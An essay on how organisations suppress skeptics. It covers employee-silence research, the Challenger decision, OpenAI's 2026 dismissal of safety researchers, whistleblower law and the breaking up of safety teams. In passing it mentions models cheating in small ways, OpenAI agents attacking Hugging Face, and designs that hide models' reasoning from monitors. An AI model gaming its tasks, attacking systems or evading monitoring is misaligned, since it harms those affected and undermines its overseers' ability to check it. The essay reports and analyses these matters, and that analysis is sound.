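Colleagues watch what happens to a skeptic and draw conclusions about what would happen if they spoke up too. The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed an account of this in a 2000 paper. *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of that paper, describes an employee who disagrees openly and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues infer that the disagreement was the reason, which may be untrue. They tell others, and before long many people believe that the company punishes dissent. Similarly, if managers ignore a few suggestions about one policy, staff may conclude that managers ignore all suggestions and that speaking up is useless.

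When a project suppresses skeptics, its managers hear less bad news and may not realise that they are missing any. In Morrison and Milliken's account, managers may take silence to mean consensus and success, which makes the next objector look like an isolated troublemaker. Managers who already think their staff are selfish or badly informed will be especially quick to draw that conclusion. They then consult staff less, and the staff become less committed, as the managers had expected. This is a theory about how silence develops, and Morrison and Milliken did not follow a company through the steps.

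Managers can badly misread a drop in objections. In the earlier example of twenty researchers, even a sound model drew about three objections. Suppose a dismissal then frightens everyone into objecting only a fifth as often, and the next model draws two. A manager who doesn't know about the fear will be reassured, because at the old rates two objections would mean about a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw. At the new rates, the chance is about 13%, which is high enough to justify a pause. The example assumes that the researchers decide independently, and the size of the drop is invented.

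For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. The most common subjects they avoided were the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%) and problems with how the organisation worked (35%), and 20% had kept quiet about something unethical or unfair.

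Thirty percent of them stayed silent partly because they feared a bad label, such as "troublemaker", and 27.5% because they feared damaging a relationship they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, slightly more than the 22.5% who feared punishment such as losing a job or promotion. So a company could silence many of its staff by ignoring what they say, even if it punished no one.

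Of the 34 people who had kept silent about a problem, 26 said that colleagues also knew about it and felt uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet from what happened to others. One woman said she kept quiet because she knew how her boss had answered a colleague who raised the same matter.

These figures come from a small group of volunteers in part-time business classes at one university. Interviewers had asked them to recall occasions when they kept silent, so their reasons for keeping silent are more useful than the 85% figure. The interviews don't show how much the silence harmed employers or how often the silent employees were right.

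Some people keep quiet even when their boss hasn't given them a reason to. Amy Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that she and James Detert analysed interviews with more than 230 employees from every level and region of a large multinational high-tech company, and found that people held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. In four studies, reported in their paper on the research, *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011), they identified five beliefs about the risks of speaking up that people hold without questioning them. They developed survey questions to measure these beliefs and found that they helped to explain silence beyond other known causes. One belief is that managers feel they own current practices and will take criticism of them personally. Another is that nobody should raise a problem without solid proof or a solution.

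Detert and Edmondson suggested that people pick up these beliefs early, from parents, teachers and coaches. If so, a friendly manager has limited power to change them. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, tested whether the workplace matters as well. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that people who worked together tended to share these beliefs. The shared beliefs were related to people's reasons for silence even after allowing for how open their managers seemed. The survey did not follow the teams over time, so it can't show that suppression created the beliefs.

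### The Challenger launch

The demand for proof on the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 had terrible consequences. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. At ignition, the pressure forced each joint slightly open, and the rings had to spring outwards almost instantly to keep hot gas from escaping, but cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

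Engineers also had evidence from flights. After a launch in January 1985, with the seals at 53°F, they found black soot where hot gas had blown past some of the seals. In July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his managers that the seals could cause a catastrophe and kill people. On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, he and his colleagues expected the seals to be at about 29°F for the next morning's launch. They and their vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended by telephone that NASA wait until the seals were at 53°F or warmer.

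NASA's managers attacked the recommendation. They argued that temperature did not seem to explain the damage, since gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and they objected that Thiokol was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" asked Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

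Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with photographs and sketches, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend launching, without giving the engineers a vote. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

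Boisjoly and Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident that Thiokol normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but that night its engineers had to show that it was not. Nobody had ever launched in such cold, so the engineers couldn't prove that the launch was unsafe, and nobody could prove that it was safe either. The outcome therefore depended on which side had to supply the proof.

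The engineers had also left out some of their best evidence. The discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern on their own. The commission added the flights with undamaged seals and found heat damage on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If somebody had charted those numbers that evening, the engineers might have won the argument even though they bore the burden of proof.

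The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that deliberate silencing mattered less than what engineers and managers had gradually learned to accept. The seals had first shown damage in 1981, although the design allowed for none. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly again. Each safe return made similar or slightly worse damage seem normal, which Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. By 1986, on her account, the managers were following their usual rules, which included challenging an engineer's data harshly. Boisjoly's group had to argue against conclusions that their own company had helped reach.

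Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than a story about bullying managers does. The engineers had spoken up, and nobody had dismissed them for it. The last half-hour is harder to explain by routine alone, because the managers excluded the engineers from a decision that depended on engineering, and the objection never reached the people in charge of the launch. Both accounts can be right, since years of accepting damage would make the engineers' alarm look unreasonable and easy to overrule.

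The two explanations suggest different remedies, though. If managers silenced the engineers, protecting people who speak up should help. If Vaughan is right, protection would not have been enough, and somebody should have reviewed the earlier decisions to accept the damage. An AI company that finds its models cheating in small ways and keeps releasing them could similarly come to accept the cheating as normal, without silencing anybody.

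### What suppression costs

The first harm from suppressing skeptics is that the project loses information. Researchers have measured how often people say they keep quiet, but they mostly have to infer how much harm that silence does. The Challenger disaster shows that the harm can be enormous, but it is one case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster. A manager who silenced a mistaken skeptic and finished on time would leave no such record, so the benefits of suppression are also largely unmeasured.

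The number of people who leave a project doesn't show why they left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a person can), and about 16 remained. He thought they were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. This is a critic's estimate, without a comparison to turnover elsewhere in the company. Motives also vary. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI later in 2024 partly because he wanted more freedom to publish, but in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* he called it an exciting place for many kinds of work.

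Leaks may increase when people have no other way to be heard. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point, accepting that employees should raise concerns through an adequate anonymous process first if one exists, but asking that they be free to go public until then. The OpenAI employees whose emails executives had brushed aside later described the exchange to a newspaper without permission. That fits the idea, but it doesn't show that a better hearing would have kept them from talking, and some people leak for other reasons.

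The harm to public trust is the least certain. Local, state and federal officials asked questions about the Hugging Face attack, but they probably would have even if nobody had warned OpenAI beforehand. The report of ignored warnings most likely made the company's assurances harder to believe, though how much harder is a guess.

A company's employees may still distrust managers who no longer want to suppress dissent. Morrison and Milliken expect employees who have learned to keep quiet to be cynical when management asks for honest feedback. They suggest that convincing these employees may take new top managers, anonymous channels and rewards for people who bring risky information.

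## How can punishment for dissent be told from a justified dismissal?

People who criticise a project can also break company rules, and the company may have to dismiss them for it. But a company can also use a broken rule as a pretext for dismissing an employee because they raised a concern, which is a form of retaliation. Outsiders see much the same thing in both cases, because a critic leaves and the company mentions a policy.

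A manager may also have mixed motives, such as sincere anger about a leak and relief at being rid of a nuisance. Asking whether the company would have dismissed an employee who had done the same thing but had never dissented is therefore more helpful than asking what the manager felt.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, co-written by Wang, that urged developers to preserve chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people monitor a model. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of what followed, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

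All three had voiced their worries in public, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10%. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Korbak wrote that much of what OpenAI did made him unhappy, and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

They also argued their case inside the company. That summer, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel that included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with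 a board member and a senior executive. He also says he got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, then showed him a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack as an outside assessor. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him. He used both OpenAI's Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

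On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused" but also raised concerns about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff questioned several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to delete automatically.

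About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

On 8 October they published a four-page letter asking OpenAI's safety leadership to keep the company's promise to let outside assessors work inside it, to keep its models monitorable and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over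 AI risks*). A research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

The two sides disagree on these points:

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What neither has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | It suspected them of passing secret model designs to Greenblatt. | They deny leaking anything to anyone. Greenblatt denies giving reporters confidential information. | Who The Information's source was |
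| Contact with outside assessors | It told Forlini of a "pattern of misconduct" and did not link the dismissals to METR. | Korbak and Balesni say managers cited their contact with outside safety groups. They say board members and top executives knew of it. | Which message broke which rule |
| Signal | The company hadn't approved its use, but this was not the only reason. | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. | What the deleted messages said |
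| An executive's email | It had no problem with Wang's access itself. | Wang says this was the reason she received. She had asked IT to remove the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it. | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access |
| Motive | The three broke clear policies. | The company punished them for putting safety first. | How the executives reached their decision |

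Because the messages were deleted, OpenAI can't quote them to prove a leak, and the researchers can't produce them as proof that they were harmless unless somebody kept a copy.

### Developments since October

Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists. Their involvement has not made the facts clearer, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued.

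On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attacks by its agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case could make internal documents public, but it concerns the attacks and not the dismissals.

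On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the assessors may talk to OpenAI's researchers and engineers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The October letter had asked OpenAI to clearly explain how employees may work with outside safety groups. Permission to talk to assessors helps, but employees also need to know which facts they can't share and which channels they may use.

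### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI also cited a leak when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a year after he wrote his memo on security. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that the first reports didn't make clear what he had leaked. He says it was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

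Aschenbrenner also says the company gave him an official warning for sending the security memo to the board, an account Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*. He says someone told him when he was dismissed that the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. Her case involved no leak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee and said her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised. She denies the accusation.

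In a leak case, the dissent and the alleged offence can be the same act, as when a researcher shows a worrying document to an outsider. Beiermeister's alleged offence was separate from her objections, so an investigator could ask whether she discriminated against the man, and how OpenAI had treated other managers who did so, without judging whether she was right about adult mode.

Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's record justifies suspicion, and it does justify some, since three such disputes at one company look like a pattern. But a company with many outspoken employees will sometimes have good reason to dismiss one, and reporters are more likely to write about that dismissal than about others. To know whether OpenAI targets critics, someone would have to compare how often it dismisses them with how often it dismisses similar employees who keep quiet, and only OpenAI has those figures.

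### Signs of a pretext

Outsiders can weigh the signs of a pretext as they would a skeptic's warning. Timing is the one that people notice first. Suppose a quarter of disputed dismissals are pretexts, and that 80% of pretexts come within a month of a complaint by the employee. If the employee seldom complains, perhaps 10% of honest dismissals would do so by chance. Close timing is then eight times as likely with a pretext, and raises the probability from 25% to about 73%. But if the employee complains every week, any dismissal comes soon after a complaint and the probability stays at 25%. (These numbers are invented.)

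Korbak had raised concerns about monitoring for months, so the date of his dismissal is weak evidence of punishment. The leak inquiry also offers an innocent explanation for the date. Timing is stronger evidence when the dismissal comes just before the employee is due to do something specific. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) is a retaliation suit by a former engineer at xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, he alleges that the company dismissed him days before he was to present safety recommendations to its leaders. If that is true, xAI will need a good explanation for the date.

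When a company dismisses someone, it should be able to give its reasons in writing, and those reasons shouldn't change later. An employer that invents a reason afterwards may have to revise it as facts come out. OpenAI's general reason has stayed the same since 1 October, but the details are less settled. Its first statement mentioned policies on "accessing" sensitive information, yet a spokeswoman later said Wang's access was not itself a problem. Both statements can be true if OpenAI objected to something else she did, but it has not said what. The three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

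The best test is probably whether the company treats similar breaches equally, because that comes closest to showing what would have happened to an employee who had not dissented. Korbak says disappearing messages are common practice in Silicon Valley. The case for a pretext would be strong if other OpenAI staff used them with outsiders and received only a reminder of the rules, and weak if OpenAI dismissed everyone it caught doing so. Investigators questioned other people in the same inquiry, but the public doesn't know what the investigators found on those people's phones or what happened to those people.

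All three were prominent critics, but an honest inquiry could have led to the same dismissals. The leak concerned monitoring, and the investigators suspected an outside safety researcher, so they would naturally look at employees who worked on monitoring and knew him. Those employees were also the most likely to criticise the company's record on it. If OpenAI had questioned 20 people, 5 of them outspoken, and dismissed 3 at random, the chance of picking only outspoken ones would have been less than 1%. That low figure doesn't show that the three were punished for dissent, because a leak inquiry doesn't select people at random.

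Confirmation of the breach by an independent investigator who had seen the evidence would be much more convincing to outsiders than another statement from OpenAI. OpenAI's own security investigators conducted the interviews, and the company has announced no outside review. That is only weak evidence of a pretext, since honest companies also investigate leaks themselves.

Employees should also have a chance to answer the charge before the company decides. The three did speak to investigators in September, but employees can't rebut an accusation without knowing what it is. Balesni asked OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing, and predicted that it wouldn't "because our firing was pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The simultaneous meetings and the guard are weaker signs of punishment for dissent, because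 a company that believed it had found three leakers would also want to stop them from warning each other or copying files.

On this evidence OpenAI handled the dismissals badly, but its motive remains unknown. Bad procedure makes a pretext more likely but doesn't prove one, because honest employers also skip steps when they are alarmed. Balesni allowed for this in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, saying that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. OpenAI's records of how it treated similar breaches would probably be the best evidence of its motive, followed by the messages executives exchanged before the meetings.

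### Why a company may keep good reasons to itself

A company that fired someone for a legitimate reason may still be unable to explain it in public. If OpenAI said which message revealed which feature of Astra, it would confirm the feature to every rival. An employee can sue over a false and damaging accusation, and lawyers can use anything the company says in a later case. Privacy is also an obstacle, since OpenAI could hardly publish the complaint against Beiermeister without exposing the man she allegedly wronged.

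Being candid about the reasons for a dismissal can also backfire. Mowshowitz points out that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done to get fired, and that this made the company look worse. Company lawyers who remember this might well advise managers to say as little as possible next time.

These reasons for not telling the public are much weaker reasons for not telling the employee, who already knows whatever secret they are supposed to have mishandled. A company could also show its evidence to an independent reviewer, who would publish only a conclusion. Either step would do OpenAI little harm if its case is good.

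### Why colleagues may be afraid anyway

A justified dismissal can frighten people almost as much as a pretext does, because colleagues don't see the evidence either. Suppose an employee is 90% sure that OpenAI had good reasons. If it did not, the employee thinks, raising a similar concern would carry a one-in-five chance of dismissal. The overall risk is then only 2%. But if $2 million of unvested shares is at stake, that is an expected loss of $40,000 for giving a warning that mostly benefits other people. (These figures are also invented.)

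Uncertainty about the rules makes this worse. If nobody knows what the three did wrong, cautious colleagues will avoid anything that looks similar, including things the company allows. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is an interested party, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff, but the fear he describes is what one would expect. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

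A company can reduce the fear without discussing the case. Anthropic, for example, has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories such as model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. Employees can follow a rule like that without guessing what they may share. The rule also shows that OpenAI's worry about its designs was normal, since a rival that gives METR more access guards the same information. But clear rules won't be enough if people think the company ignores them when it dislikes somebody. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI needs to show that criticism doesn't harm a career, which it can do only over time.

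### How American courts test for retaliation

In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. An unexplained dismissal is therefore not illegal in itself. An employer breaks the law if it acts for a forbidden reason, such as a report that a whistleblower law protects. Employees rarely have direct proof of that, since the evidence is mostly in their employer's files. Several American laws deal with this by dividing the burden of proof, in what lawyers call the contributing-factor test:

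1. The employee shows that they did something the law protects, such as reporting a danger to a manager, and that the employer knew about it.
2. The employee shows that the employer then acted against them, for instance by dismissing them.
3. The employee shows that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in that decision. It doesn't have to be the main one.
4. If the employee proves all this, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If it can't, the employee wins.

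Clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard than "more likely than not". Suppose a jury decides that a report contributed to a dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The company loses, because 60% meets only the lower standard.

The US Supreme Court explained the third step in *Murray v. UBS Securities*, a unanimous decision of February 2024. Trevor Murray wrote reports on securities backed by commercial mortgages for customers of the bank UBS, and had to certify that they expressed his own views. He told his manager that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. The manager later recommended removing him from the team, despite having given him a good review, and UBS dismissed him.

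A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge hadn't required jurors to find that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law he sued under, doesn't require proof of that intent. An employer can be liable if it treated a whistleblower worse because of his report, even if his manager bore him no grudge and believed he would be happier in another job.

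In February 2025 the appeals court set the verdict aside again and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray, and the appeals court thought this was too loose. So a report must have actually contributed to the dismissal, even if only slightly.

Aschenbrenner's account shows how powerful the test could be. If a court believed him and the law had protected his memo, the remark that the memo had turned a warning into a dismissal would satisfy the third step. It would also make the fourth almost impossible for OpenAI to meet, because it implies that he would have received only a warning without the memo.

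### What the law protects in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the contributing-factor test to companies that train the largest AI models. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

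SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

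SB 53 may or may not help Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Their jobs probably qualify, although OpenAI could dispute Wang's because she was a programme manager. Their warnings to executives might count if they described a specific danger, but a general belief that AI development is too fast probably would not. SB 53 doesn't list outside assessors among the people an employee may report to. OpenAI could therefore say that it dismissed the three for unprotected conversations, and they would have to show that their protected warnings also contributed. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them for the conversations alone, and how it treated other employees who used Signal would matter a great deal.

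Protection in the European Union covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who have left, as long as they learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They can report inside the company or to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities don't act in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

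The directive also puts a lighter burden of proof on employees than SB 53 does. If someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had good grounds. But the directive works through the laws of the member states, so it probably does little for a researcher dismissed in San Francisco.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then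 control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies. The bill has supporters in both parties, so the change of control won't necessarily stop it from passing.

### What the law leaves out

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but much of what worries skeptics is legal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the risks that the signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* feared in 2024 weren't yet illegal. SB 53 protects reports of a catastrophic danger even where nobody has broken a law, but it doesn't cover smaller dangers. Beiermeister's objections to adult mode, for example, concerned harm to children that would be serious but probably never meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. She might have had some protection under California's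 general whistleblower law, but only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the product would break the law. The federal bill would go further by covering a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

SB 53 protects only people whose work includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out a product engineer, recruiter or economist who happens to find evidence of danger. Contractors don't clearly qualify either. The federal bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role.

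Trade secrets are a harder case because a convincing warning about a model often has to describe how the model works. Under the EU directive, a protected report doesn't count as a breach of trade secrecy if the person needed to reveal the secret to expose the wrongdoing. A 2016 federal law lets Americans give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover warnings about lawful dangers, or disclosures to reporters or outside assessors. A researcher who believes a model's design makes it impossible to monitor may therefore have no clearly protected way to show that design to METR without the company's permission.

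## What happens when skeptics are moved to other work?

Whether reassigning a skeptic is a humane alternative to dismissal depends on what the skeptic can still find out, whom they can still influence and who takes over their old work.

### Four kinds of transfer

Some skeptics ask to move because they don't want to work on something they think is wrong. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at an Indiana factory until it closed his department and moved him to one that made turrets for tanks. The other departments made weapons too, and the company refused to lay him off, so he quit. In 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits because he quit. American employers must accommodate religious beliefs unless doing so would substantially burden the business, and federal guidelines extend this duty to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious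 ones. A researcher who objects to a frontier project on such grounds might therefore have a claim to other work.

People who move for reasons of conscience usually give up the information and influence that came with the old job, and they may be glad to. Moving is a milder step than that of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project altogether. The employer has to find a replacement, who will probably object less. Moving may satisfy someone who only wanted no part in the work, but it doesn't remove a danger they warned about.

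A skeptic can also move into a job that tests the project or repairs it. Allan McDonald refused to approve the Challenger launch for Thiokol, and the company took away most of his responsibilities after he told the presidential commission what had happened. A congressman then proposed barring Thiokol from NASA contracts, after which the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joints. A skeptic who becomes a tester usually needs more access than before, and someone else has to take over their old job. The new role carries real influence if a failed test can hold up a release. If it can't, the main benefit is that the company can say a well-known critic checked the model.

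When a company moves a skeptic to a job with no part in the release decision, the skeptic stops attending release meetings and receiving test results. They hear about both from former colleagues, if at all, and can influence the project only through them. Management picks someone else to do their old work or leaves it undone. The company may describe the new job as a promotion, sometimes accurately.

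When a company dissolves a team, the members lose their leader, their shared budget and the standing to speak for their subject. Each now follows a new manager's priorities, and how much information they can still see depends on where they are reassigned. If only one skeptic moves, the remaining colleagues can keep working on the question, but after a dissolution no one may be assigned to it.

### What OpenAI did with its safety teams

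OpenAI has dissolved three teams that worked on long-term risk since 2024. Not all their members doubted the company's direction, so these cases are better evidence of what happens to the work than of how the company treats skeptics.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team never received anything close to that, according to half a dozen people familiar with it (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). One of them said nobody had defined the promise, so it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Executives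 also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra computing time between quarterly budgets.

The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Five sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors dismissed Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever didn't come back to work afterward, and the team lost the only person with enough standing to win arguments about its budget. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. If the five sources are right, the team had lost much of its influence months before the company dissolved it.

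Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company said it was integrating their work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the resignations that week can't fully explain the dissolution.

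Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted that work to focus more on testing models under development, with a "very tight feedback loop", than on theories about controlling future ones. This was partly a disagreement about method, on which reasonable people can differ, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't get what the company had promised.

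Two months later OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, from its Preparedness team to work on reasoning. He had set up the team the year before to test models for catastrophic risks before their release. OpenAI told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but someone who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent. Both could be right, because reasoning has been central to OpenAI's research since it released its first reasoning model that September, but Mądry no longer ran the tests that could count against a release. Altman said that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the team. No public evidence shows that Mądry had objected to anything, so calling his transfer a response to dissent would be a guess.

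The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) quotes him as saying his research would be "more impactful externally". In his farewell post, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready. He also wrote that the team's economists would join the new chief economist, the rest of the staff would join other teams, and some projects would pass to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building.

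The handover was orderly, but parts of it didn't last. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research in 2025 because publishing was difficult. In early 2026 OpenAI also disbanded Mission Alignment, after about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

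Mission Alignment was probably not the successor to Superalignment, though some outlets call it that, including The Next Web in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Data Phoenix describes the team's task as explaining OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and helping to keep the company's internal operations consistent with it. If that description is right, OpenAI lost a group that compared the company's conduct with its promises, but not a research programme on controlling superhuman systems.

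Achiam's job as chief futurist was to study how the world would change in response to AI. He had held it for about five months when he announced his departure in July 2026. He was leaving after nearly nine years at OpenAI, which had not named a successor, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

### Is safety work better spread across teams?

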